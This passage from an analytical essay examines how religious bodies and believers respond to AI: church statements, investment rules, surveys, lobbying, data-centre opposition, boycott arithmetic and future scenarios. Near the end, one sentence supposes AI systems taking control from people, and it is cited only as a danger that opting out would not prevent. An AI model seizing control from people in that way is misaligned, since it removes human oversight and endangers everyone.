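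At the same meeting, the bishops changed their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions and investors also use. Their conference will no longer invest in companies whose AI fails "to safeguard the dignity of the human person". It will also press companies to protect children online and support workers who lose their jobs to automation. The investment rule is the nearest the American bishops have come to refusal, but it restricts investment, not the use of AI. Its effect will depend on which companies they exclude, and an excluded company could probably raise money elsewhere, as a brewery can when an Islamic bank refuses to finance it.

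Catholic hospitals may give the Church more practical influence. Stanley cites a Catholic Health Association figure that they treat more than one in seven American patients each day. Without waiting for Congress, a hospital group of that size could refuse to buy diagnostic software unless a doctor reviewed its conclusions. Charles Camosy, a bioethicist who advises the task force, says he wants to keep human beings at the centre of healthcare even where AI improves results.

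Southern Baptists took a position earlier, in June 2023, when their annual convention passed a resolution that accepted AI as a powerful technology and asked civic, industry and church leaders to develop, regulate and use it with great care. The resolution was based on the belief that people have value because God made them in his image, not because of what they can do. That belief gives Baptists a reason to object if employers treat people as worthless once a machine can do their jobs, but it doesn't require Baptists to avoid AI.

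In May 2025 two evangelical leaders close to Donald Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent the president an open letter on AI. They supported the rapid development of tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Their objection is in some ways narrower than the pope's, since it doesn't apply to most commercial AI. It is also bolder, because several frontier companies say they are trying to build such machines.

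In another letter in November 2025, a group of 43 faith leaders opposed federal plans to override state AI laws. They asked the federal government to leave existing protections in place, so they did not have to agree on what a good AI law would contain.

### Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist and Latter-day Saint views

No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist leader has the pope's authority over a worldwide organisation, so statements from these religions usually represent a council, a movement or one scholar. The broadest joint commitment is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican first signed with Microsoft and IBM in 2020. Representatives of eleven religions, including Buddhism, Hinduism and Islam, gathered in Hiroshima in July 2024 to support it. The signatories promised to respect principles such as transparency, inclusion and privacy, which are conditions on building AI. The document includes no penalty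 for signatories who ignore them.

A Muslim essay comes closest to defending refusal. *The Future and the Artificial* (2024) describes a good future from an Islamic perspective as one in which both individuals and groups keep "the option to say no" to AI in infrastructure, devices, products, services and institutions. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published it alongside essays by other religious thinkers in its project *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*.

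Infrastructure is the most demanding item on that list. A person can decline to buy an AI device, but she can't easily decline the AI that manages her city's electricity or screens payments at her bank. To preserve her choice, somebody would have to keep an alternative running, perhaps for very few people. A collective right to refuse would be more practical for such systems, but a town that refused would also be deciding for residents who wanted AI.

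The Buddhist essay in the series raises concerns about freedom of attention and warns against a future of almost effortless satisfaction and "frictionless choice". This warning resembles the Lakewood rabbis' complaint about study without toil. A Hindu essay is more hopeful and calls for using AI for human welfare, sustainability and spiritual development. Both essays give the views of individual writers.

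Some religious groups have held meetings about AI as well as writing essays. In November 2024 the Christian Council of Nigeria and the Muslim organisation Jama'atu Nasril Islam met in Abuja, with FLI as co-organiser. They agreed that religious leaders should help direct the country's approach to AI through education and governance. In July 2025, a group of 25 African bishops and archbishops discussed how the race towards AGI affects African culture and society. That September, the Hindu movement All World Gayatri Parivar hosted a conference in Haridwar, India, attended by the speaker of the lower house of parliament and the head of the government's AI programme.

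The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are often called Mormons, began by setting principles for its own use of AI, which its leaders published for church employees and departments in March 2024. Under these principles, AI should support people's connection with God without replacing it, and the church should disclose when it uses AI, protect personal information and remain accountable for the results. The principles restrict the use of AI as an Amish phone shed restricts the use of the telephone, but far more mildly. In November 2025, Latter-day Saint scholars, technologists and leaders met at the church's offices in Salt Lake City to discuss AI risks in light of their theology. Gerrit Gong, one of the church's twelve apostles, spoke at the meeting.

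### Contact with safety groups

AI safety groups have encouraged much of this activity. FLI's programme helped organise the Nigerian, African and Indian meetings, and it supports the initiative that coordinated the Salt Lake City meeting. FLI argues that about 84% of people belong to a traditional religion, yet religious views are largely absent from discussions of AI strategy. It says it wants to help believers voice their own concerns, but it also has its own position. At a Vatican forum in October 2024, its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged the Church to draw a clear line between useful AI tools and the pursuit of AGI, which he presented as an attempt to build a digital god.

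In September 2025 Tegmark joined a working group at the Vatican led by Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI. The group included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They appealed to Pope Leo for "moral red lines", including a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Several of the appeal's best-known backers were scientists trying to persuade the pope, so it does not represent Catholic teaching.

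The scientists seem to have persuaded Leo only in part. When he presented the encyclical eight months later, he called for moral discernment and public control of AI but did not mention a ban on superintelligence. His later preference for reliable systems over powerful, unpredictable ones is closer to the scientists' argument, but he could have reached that view without them, since *Antiqua et Nova* had already stressed human responsibility.

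The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, is recruiting pastors through a coalition called *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*. The coalition is open to individual leaders and whole denominations, and offers a handbook with model policies and sermon ideas, and an eight-week course for small groups. It wants clergy involved because, it says, they speak every week to people whom lawmakers rarely reach. But joining commits a pastor to nothing, and members can stay private and only receive a monthly digest, so a long membership list would be weak evidence of how many congregations had heard a sermon on AI, let alone changed their behaviour.

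AI safety groups give religious leaders technical knowledge that they often lack. The groups also choose the speakers and supply the materials, so some apparently religious demands may have started with secular campaigners. Positions that the safety groups would not have chosen are better evidence of independent religious concern. One example is the Catholic emphasis on workers' rights, which goes back to 1891. A church statement that repeated only the standard arguments about superintelligence would be weaker evidence.

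### Contact with AI companies

Stanley reports that AI companies, for their part, are increasingly asking for religious leaders' views as executives warn about AI's destructive potential and debate how to make models morally good. A series of meetings called the Faith-AI Covenant has brought religious leaders together with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The most prominent meeting was at the Vatican in May, when Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Fortune (2026) called him a "curious speaker" because he is a self-declared atheist and a billionaire co-founder of one of the companies whose technology the pope was warning about. Anthropic published the full speech (Olah, 2026).

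Olah said that every frontier company, including his own, faces pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, such as commercial survival, competition in research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He said the industry therefore needs critics who don't share those incentives and will tell companies when they are failing. He suggested three subjects for the Church: how to share the gains from AI with poor countries, what a good life would look like when AI is everywhere, and what AI models are. He said his research team keeps finding internal states in the models that work like joy, fear or grief, and that he did not know what this meant.

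On the hopeful reading, such contact gives religions influence. Olah publicly conceded that good intentions would not be enough, and critics can quote that concession against Anthropic whenever it resists outside scrutiny. Researchers who hear only from colleagues and investors may also overlook objections that are obvious to a bishop or an imam. Leo thanked Olah for coming and accepted his invitation "to walk together".

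On a suspicious reading, companies gain approval and give up little. Appearing beside the pope makes a company look responsible to the public, whatever it does next. Chat GPT Is Eating the World found it unclear why Anthropic was the only company invited to speak. Olah also said that faith leaders shared the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". That wording invites religious leaders to discuss how companies should build AI, but not whether they should build some kinds at all.

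So far the Church has not acted as if Anthropic had won it over. Five months after sharing a platform with Olah, Leo said that machines are "tools, not persons", and warned against granting them rights. Olah's description of the models had left their status much more open, though he had not asked for them to have rights. The American bishops adopted an investment rule that could exclude the companies they were meeting. These actions count against the fear that contact with AI companies silences religious critics.

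There is less evidence that religious leaders have changed what companies do. Olah's speech announced no change to Anthropic's models or plans. A convincing case would be a company that delayed a release, dropped a feature or accepted outside checks after religious leaders asked it to, when it had not already planned to. Such cases would be easier to find if religious bodies published what they asked for at each meeting and how the company answered.

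### Do religious people use or distrust AI more than others?

A church's official statement may not reflect its members' views, as the figures on Catholics and contraception showed. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults about AI. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Almost three-quarters said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Many people outside strict religious communities therefore object to AI as a spiritual adviser, though some of them may be atheists who see no point in spiritual advice from anyone.

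In the same survey, 62% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Pew's large religion survey of 2023–24 found that about 29% of American adults had no religious affiliation. Even if every one of them were a frequent user, at least 33% of all adults would have to be both religiously affiliated and frequent users. That is nearly half of affiliated adults:

(62 − 29) ÷ (100 − 29) ≈ 46%

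If religion made no difference, the figure would be 62%. The calculation combines two surveys, relies on people's guesses about when they are using AI, and covers far more than chatbots, so it can't show whether religious Americans use AI somewhat less than others. But it does rule out religious abstention on an Amish scale as the explanation for most of the difference between users and non-users.

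Religious distrust seems to depend on the technology. When Pew surveyed 10,260 American adults in November 2021, highly religious people were more likely than others to think that using brain chips to improve mental ability would be meddling with nature. A brain chip alters a person's body, so it raises religious objections that an AI assistant for spreadsheets doesn't.

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), the psychologists Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright found that people were more open to AI recommendations after being prompted to think about God. They suggest this is because thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that human advisers are fallible. The experiments measured how a brief prompt affected choices such as which product to buy, so they don't show that regular churchgoers use AI more. But they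 are a reason not to assume that religious people are more likely to distrust AI.

Simple comparisons between believers and other people can also mislead, because religious Americans are older on average and older people use chatbots less. To measure the effect of religion itself, researchers would need to control for age and similar differences, and ask separately about using chatbots for work, companionship and spiritual advice.

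### Effects on law

The clearest request with a known result concerns weapons. Leo made it on October 30, 2026, about three weeks before the end of a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms. He had powerful secular allies in the secretary-general of the United Nations and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who in August had urged governments to begin negotiating binding rules.

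Governments at the UN arms conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. The conference works by consensus, so one government can block a decision that nearly everyone else supports. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its contents and legal status open.

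Despite this failure, the pope may have strengthened the resolve of governments that already favoured a ban. But under a consensus rule, a campaign also has to persuade the most reluctant government, and neither Moscow nor Washington changed its position enough to allow negotiations.

In the United States, religious leaders opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws, and two such attempts failed in Congress in 2025. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year block from a budget bill. The 43 faith leaders wrote their letter when supporters of the block tried to put similar language into the annual defence bill. Congress left that language out in December.

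The letter probably deserves little credit, because the Senate had rejected the idea almost unanimously four months earlier. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also opposed the original block, and many of them had more direct influence over senators than a group of clergy did. The letter may have helped some conservative members vote against their party's leaders, but the outcome would probably have been the same without it. The victory was also incomplete, because later that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

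Moore and Rodriguez's letter to the president has had no obvious result either. Sixteen months after they warned Trump about uncontrollable machines smarter than people, he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Silverman. He thought the new term better reflected the technology's potential. The order changed only terminology, but it hardly suggests he had come to share their fear.

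Influence on public debate is harder to measure. *Experts* (Christian, 2026) reported that two Catholic AI experts said in September 2026 that the Church was already helping to shape the discussion of a slowdown. They could be right, but they were describing the influence of their own Church, and several leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the same time. If Congress passes a law after hearing from bishops, safety researchers, unions and company executives, it will be hard to tell how much each group influenced it.

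Local decisions about data centres may offer better evidence. A county board has only a few members, who usually vote in public after a hearing, so researchers can see who spoke and whether anyone changed their mind. They could compare similar proposals that congregations did and didn't organise against. They would still have to separate religious objections from complaints about water, noise and electricity bills, which believers share with their neighbours.

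## How religious refusal could change the course of AI

People who refuse AI for religious reasons could deprive AI companies of customers, workers, political support, building sites or access to whole countries. Losing a customer matters least, because the companies can usually find another. Getting around a law or a missing permit would be much harder.

### Lost customers

The effect of a boycott depends on how fast the market is growing. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose demand for AI grows by a factor *g* each year, and a share *s* of potential customers refuse to buy it. Demand is then always 1 − *s* times what it would have been, so it reaches any given level later by

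delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) ÷ ln *g*

If 10% of people refuse, demand has to grow by an extra 11% to make up for them. When demand triples every year (*g* = 3), that takes about five weeks.

| Share who refuse | Demand triples each year | Demand grows 50% a year | Demand grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 20 hours | 2 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 5 weeks | 3 months | 7 months |
| 30% | 4 months | 11 months | 2 years |

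The top row is about right for the Amish and Haredim. Together they number roughly 2.5 million, while OpenAI alone has more than a billion users. If they would all otherwise have been customers and all refused AI, they would delay companies by less than a day. The real delay would be shorter, since many are young children and some of the adults already use chatbots. Even if all the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, about 17% of humanity, refused AI, the delay would be only two months with demand tripling each year.

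The formula leaves out several things that could make a boycott stronger or weaker. Demand cannot triple forever, and once the market stops growing, companies never make up for the missing customers. Refusal could also spread, so that *s* rises every year. Lower sales might discourage investors, which would reduce *g*. But if companies have too few chips to serve everyone who wants AI, they can sell the refusers' share to others and lose nothing. The formula also counts every customer equally, although one large bank may spend more on AI than thousands of households.

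### Workers who decline

Workers can refuse to use AI or refuse to build it. The two Americans known to have religious exemptions, Erin Maus and David Durman, refused to use it. Mollman reports that the University of Kentucky, where Durman is an administrator, had connected more than 2,000 employees with lessons on AI by June 2026. His refusal makes no difference to adoption on that scale.

More people may apply, since Durman got his exemption in about a month and called the process "very straightforward". An employer can give one editor different tasks, but if a third of its editors refused to use AI, it would have to keep a way of working without AI. Colleagues with no religious objection could then use that method too.

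Refusing to build AI should have more effect per person, because companies compete for a limited number of skilled researchers, but one resignation rarely stops a project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience in 1944, and his former colleagues tested a bomb the following summer. People with strong religious objections are also unlikely to apply to an AI company, so the company may never notice their absence. If those who already work there resign, the company loses some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

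A large group that threatened to leave together would have more power, but religious researchers belong to many faiths and disagree about AI. They will also lose bargaining power if AI takes over more of the research.

### Votes and lobbying

A law can slow the rate of growth, whereas a boycott lowers demand once and leaves the rate unchanged. Suppose a limit on computing power meant that capacity doubled each year instead of tripling. A hundredfold increase would then take 6.6 years instead of 4.2, and the delay would keep getting longer. A government would also have few companies to watch, since few build frontier AI or make its chips, and large data centres are hard to hide.

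Campaigners therefore need enough votes to change a law, which may be far fewer people than a useful boycott would take. White evangelicals made up 17% of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections, and 82% of them supported Republican candidates for the House, according to *White Evangelical Support for Republicans Ticked Up Despite Blue Tsunami* (Mesa, 2026). That means white evangelical Republicans were about 14% of the electorate. If one in ten of them had switched parties, 1.4% of all votes would have moved and the gap between the parties would have changed by 2.8 points, enough to decide a close race. If 1.4% of AI customers stopped buying, a market that triples every year would make up the loss in five days.

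But a bloc has this power only if politicians believe it might switch parties. White evangelicals barely moved in 2026, while Catholics and voters with no religion swung towards the Democrats. The sociologist Andrew Whitehead told Mesa that white evangelicals see voting Republican as "their only 'Christian' option". A Republican who supports AI companies therefore runs little risk of losing their votes in a general election.

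Evangelicals could have more influence in Republican primaries. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) classifies 23% of the Democrats elected to Congress as supporting a ban or pause on new data centres, compared with 3% of the Republicans. Evangelicals who persuaded more Republicans to support limits would change Congress more than another group of Democratic objectors would.

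So far, religious lobbyists have mostly asked for things other than slowing AI. Even the faith leaders who defended state AI laws in a letter from the Word & Wisdom Coalition (2025) called AI a tool that needed wise stewardship and said they did not want "to halt progress". Meeting their requests would protect people from some harms but might not slow frontier AI.

Religious campaigners also have rich opponents. Mickle reports in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* that the AI industry has put hundreds of millions of dollars into political groups that target its critics. Mickle also describes a coalition against the industry made up of parents, religious leaders, environmentalists and former Tea Party activists, with supporters as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. This coalition gives religious campaigners secular allies like those who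 helped earlier campaigns on cloning.

### Opposition to data centres

A data centre needs land, power, water and permits, so its neighbours can obstruct it whether or not they use AI. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects worth $68 billion for the following three months. These totals include projects that are only delayed, so they overstate how much capacity companies have lost.

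In July, New York became the first state to pause new data center construction statewide, suspending environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). After the midterms, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause. Thomas (2026) calculates in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* that these states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity. More than half of that capacity is in Texas, where the Republican governor began a pause in August.

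Religious arguments are common in the Texas debate over data centres. At a zoning meeting in Granbury in April, Matt Long, a member of a county development commission, called data centres "godless technological complexes" and asked whether dealing with Google, Meta and Amazon was "making a deal with the devil". He told The Texas Tribune (2026) that biblical prophecy warned of the surveillance data centres would make possible, and he has held prayer meetings at home to oppose them. Becca Edwards, a minister with the interfaith group Texas Impact, argues instead that God calls people to care for creation, including its water and energy. Dayenu, a Jewish climate group, cites the commandment not to waste.

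Developers could meet Edwards's objections by using less water and paying for their own power, but they have no similar way to meet Long's. Most of the new governors are closer to Edwards. In Ohio, for example, Amy Acton wants a moratorium only until data centres use union labour, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy.

It is hard to say how much the religious arguments contribute. Clayton Tucker, a Catholic who compares data centres to the apple in the Garden of Eden, became the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that he called his promise to fight data centres critical to his victory, but that the worry he heard from ranchers everywhere was about water. Data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, and Democrats did well across the country.

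In a May Gallup poll, 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed data centres, so many projects would probably have met resistance even without religious objections. In *Data Centers, Demons, and the De-Churching of America*, the conservative Protestant critic Johnson (2026) even describes the protesters as mostly unchurched people looking for something like a revival meeting.

Believers also disagree with one another. Wayne Christian, a Republican on the Texas Railroad Commission, supports data centres because Christians have historically embraced useful inventions such as the printing press. Cornwall Alliance's *We must embrace AI and data centers, not pause them* (2026) takes the same side.

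The effect on AI could still be much larger than that of a boycott. If the 41% of planned capacity disappeared for good, and capacity would otherwise have tripled each year, the delay formula would give a delay of about six months. This overstates the delay, because the governors promised pauses rather than bans. Thomas adds that the pauses target new construction, so the 56.7 gigawatts already being built around the country are less exposed. Developers can also move to one of the other 41 states, or abroad.

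Some places are trying to prevent this by acting before a developer arrives. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town, and that Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one lasting through 2031 without any specific proposal. If enough places passed moratoriums, developers would eventually run short of good sites in the United States, though not necessarily elsewhere.

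### Other countries and AI without customers

A devout country that refused AI would slow AI development at the frontier only if frontier companies needed something the country had. Most countries provide customers, whom companies can replace. Many of the most religious countries also have few AI users now, so companies would lose more future sales than current ones. Taiwan is different because of its chips, and the United States because of its companies, data centres and investors.

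If American believers won strict limits on AI at home, those limits would not bind Chinese companies, which also build leading models. American believers cannot vote in China, and American politicians who fear losing to China will resist adopting limits at all. The Catholic Church has members in nearly every country and can lobby many governments at once, but the pope's appeal for a ban on autonomous weapons did not persuade the United States or Russia.

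National limits might still slow AI development more than this suggests. Leading research depends on groups of experienced people, suppliers and investors that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. A company that is good at copying American models might also slow down if it had fewer new ones to copy. These effects would weaken over time as foreign companies trained their own researchers and built their own sites. To slow the frontier for decades, the main AI powers would probably have to agree on limits and check that the others were keeping them.

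AI can also advance without public customers. A company could keep its best model for internal use and have it design drugs, trade shares or do AI research. Refusers couldn't boycott the model directly because it wouldn't be on sale. They may also pay for internal uses of AI indirectly, as when a family that avoids chatbots buys insurance from a company that uses AI to set its prices. Governments can regulate internal use through rules on chips, electricity and large training runs, but a law that covered only products on sale wouldn't apply to it.

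### Changing what AI does

Religious groups have a better chance of influencing the kinds of AI people use than how fast companies develop it. A group too small to delay the industry can still be a profitable market. If a million people paid $10 a month for a chatbot that their religious leaders approved, the revenue would be $120 million a year. That would matter little to a frontier company but should be plenty for a small firm that adapts an existing model. Haredi filtering companies already serve such a market. As the record of Islamic banks shows, it is harder to make the approved product work differently from the ordinary one than to give it a different label.

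Limits on AI companions for children may be the easiest legal change to win. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, became active after hearing that a friend's relationship with an AI companion had nearly destroyed a marriage. He held a discussion at his church, spoke at others and helped write materials for faith leaders. He told Mickle that he wanted "common-sense regulation". Many nonreligious parents share his worry, and the White House calls on companies to protect children in its AI policy.

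Companies that earn most of their money from adults and businesses could also accept such limits without losing much revenue. But the limits would be hard to enforce, because a teenager can treat almost any general-purpose chatbot as a companion. A law that covered only products marketed as companions wouldn't apply to that use, and some of the same parents would object to checking everyone's age on privacy grounds.

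Religious groups could also try to keep certain roles for humans, such as hearing confession, sentencing a criminal or deciding to kill in war. A church can require a human priest, and a Catholic hospital can require a doctor to review every diagnosis, but religious groups would need a law to require human judges and soldiers.

Any such rule would have to give the person enough time and authority to disagree with the machine. A doctor who approves an AI diagnosis every 20 seconds satisfies a rule requiring human review, but such a quick review does patients little good. Hospitals could measure how carefully doctors review diagnoses by recording how long reviews take and how often doctors overrule the system, including on test cases with deliberate errors. Since careful review costs money, the pressure to turn it into a formality will grow as AI becomes more accurate.

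### Living beside an economy run by AI

If AI came to do nearly all the work in the wider economy, people who refused it could in principle go on trading with one another and ignore the change. A carpenter and a farmer who live by exchanging tables and food are no less skilled because a factory elsewhere makes both more cheaply.

The obvious threat to the parallel economy is that the farmer will buy the factory's table instead of the carpenter's. A community could forbid this, but it might not need to. If nobody outside wanted to buy anything that refusers made, the farmer would have no outside money to spend, and trading with the carpenter would be his best choice. The parallel economy would then survive without strict rules, though its members would be poor by outside standards.

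In practice, outsiders would want their land. *Local Opposition Blocks $68 Billion in US AI Data Centers* (Mills, 2026) reports a claim that prices in some Texas markets have risen from $40,000 to $300,000 an acre. A lobbyist for Virginia home builders, who have an interest in cheaper land, complained that data centres were outbidding housing developers there. At the Texas prices, a 60-acre farm would go from $2.4 million to $18 million. A family that sold would be rich, but its neighbours would lose a customer and live near a data centre, and their children could not afford a farm nearby. A community could reduce this danger by owning its land jointly, as the Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, already do.

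Rising land prices can hurt even people who never sell. A 1% tax on the farm's full market value would rise from $24,000 to $180,000 a year, which may be more than the farm earns. American states generally tax farmland on its value for farming instead, so the family would depend on a concession that voters could withdraw. Refusers also have to pay their taxes in ordinary money, so they need to sell something to outsiders. Their economy can't be completely closed unless the government exempts them.

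Communities that refuse AI might sell handmade furniture, home-grown food or human company, which some buyers may value more when machine-made substitutes are cheap. They could use the money to buy medicine, steel and solar panels at lower prices than today, but AI would have designed or made most of these things. A family that rejects chatbots might be willing to take an antibiotic that AI discovered, while someone who thinks all AI is corrupting would have to do without it. Communities that refuse more strictly are therefore likely to be poorer and sicker.

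All of this assumes that the wider society leaves refusers in peace. The Amish are the closest precedent, and they have lasted in a country that protects their property, defends its borders and exempts them from some of its laws. Isolated peoples without such protection have often lost their land to stronger neighbours. An AI economy might be so rich that tolerating a few million refusers would cost almost nothing. It might also have less reason to listen to them, because it would no longer need them as workers, soldiers or taxpayers. (The same wealth and technology might help closed communities keep their children, as Buck Shlegeris expects, but only those willing to use AI.)

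Opting out also does nothing to prevent a disaster that AI causes for everyone. An Amish farm without grid electricity would cope better than most homes with a cyberattack on power stations, but it would have no special protection from an engineered disease or a war between AI-armed states. AI systems that took control from people would have no reason to spare a community for having refused AI, and neither would a government that used AI to seize absolute power. Refusers who worry about these dangers need to support rules for other people, even if their tradition is to stay out of politics.

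### A reserve of skills and a comparison group

Communities that refuse AI could serve as insurance for everyone else. If people come to rely on AI for farming, teaching, accounting and repairs, they may forget how to do these things themselves. A long failure of AI systems would then be much more dangerous. Communities that kept working without AI would still have people who know how to do these things from daily practice.

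The reserve would be small, though, and would have only some of the necessary skills. There is about one Amish person, counting children, for every 800 Americans. Most Amish men in the settlements that researchers have studied no longer farm. Those who do can teach people to work with horses, but not to run a water-treatment plant, an operating theatre or a power grid. A country that wanted insurance against AI failure would do better to pay some hospitals, utilities and engineers to practise working without AI. Refusing communities could add to this at no cost to taxpayers.

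Religious communities that refuse AI could also help researchers find out how it affects people. Once nearly every child has grown up with chatbots, it will be hard to tell whether AI has changed how children concentrate, make friends or learn to write. Children who never used it would give researchers a comparison group.

Amish and Haredi children differ from other children in religion, schooling, family size and other ways, so simply comparing the groups would prove little. Comparing similar districts that allowed AI at different times would be more informative, as long as families did not choose where to live because of the rules. Secular refusers might be a better match for ordinary students. NPR's *Get with the times* reports that Luddite clubs, whose members shun smartphones, are spreading on college campuses. But members choose to join, which would also complicate a comparison, and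 most grew up with the devices they have given up.

A community's usefulness as a comparison group also shouldn't become a reason to keep people in it. Children have an interest in learning skills they will need if they leave, even if this makes the comparison worse. Researchers would need the consent of the people they studied, and some communities would refuse to be studied as well.

### Three scenarios

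If believers mostly refuse AI in private, or ask politely for rules that few politicians feel they must support, AI will develop about as fast as it would have without them. Governors would replace their construction pauses with rules on water and electricity, and building would resume. Workers would win occasional exemptions, but employers would keep few ways of working without AI. Even if the Amish and Haredim grew quickly, they could make up a shrinking share of potential AI customers as use spreads in poorer countries.

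If religious groups concentrate on demands that many secular people share, they could change how people use AI without much effect on how fast it develops. Signs of this would include laws on AI companions for children, contracts that give doctors time to overrule an AI diagnosis, and certified chatbots that measurably outperform ordinary ones on the certifier's criteria. This seems the most likely of the three scenarios because it requires the least from politicians and companies.

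Religious voters could help slow frontier AI itself if a coalition for binding limits needed their support to succeed. The clearest early sign would be Republican candidates losing primaries in devout districts because they opposed such limits. Later signs would be laws that cover existing data centres and models for internal use, and an agreement between the United States and China that lets each side inspect the other. Researchers could test whether religion mattered by checking whether politicians from devout districts changed their votes more often than those from similar secular districts. This scenario is the least likely, since most religious leaders have not asked for a slowdown and the American and Chinese governments distrust each other. A serious AI accident could change what religious leaders ask for, and the politics, within weeks.
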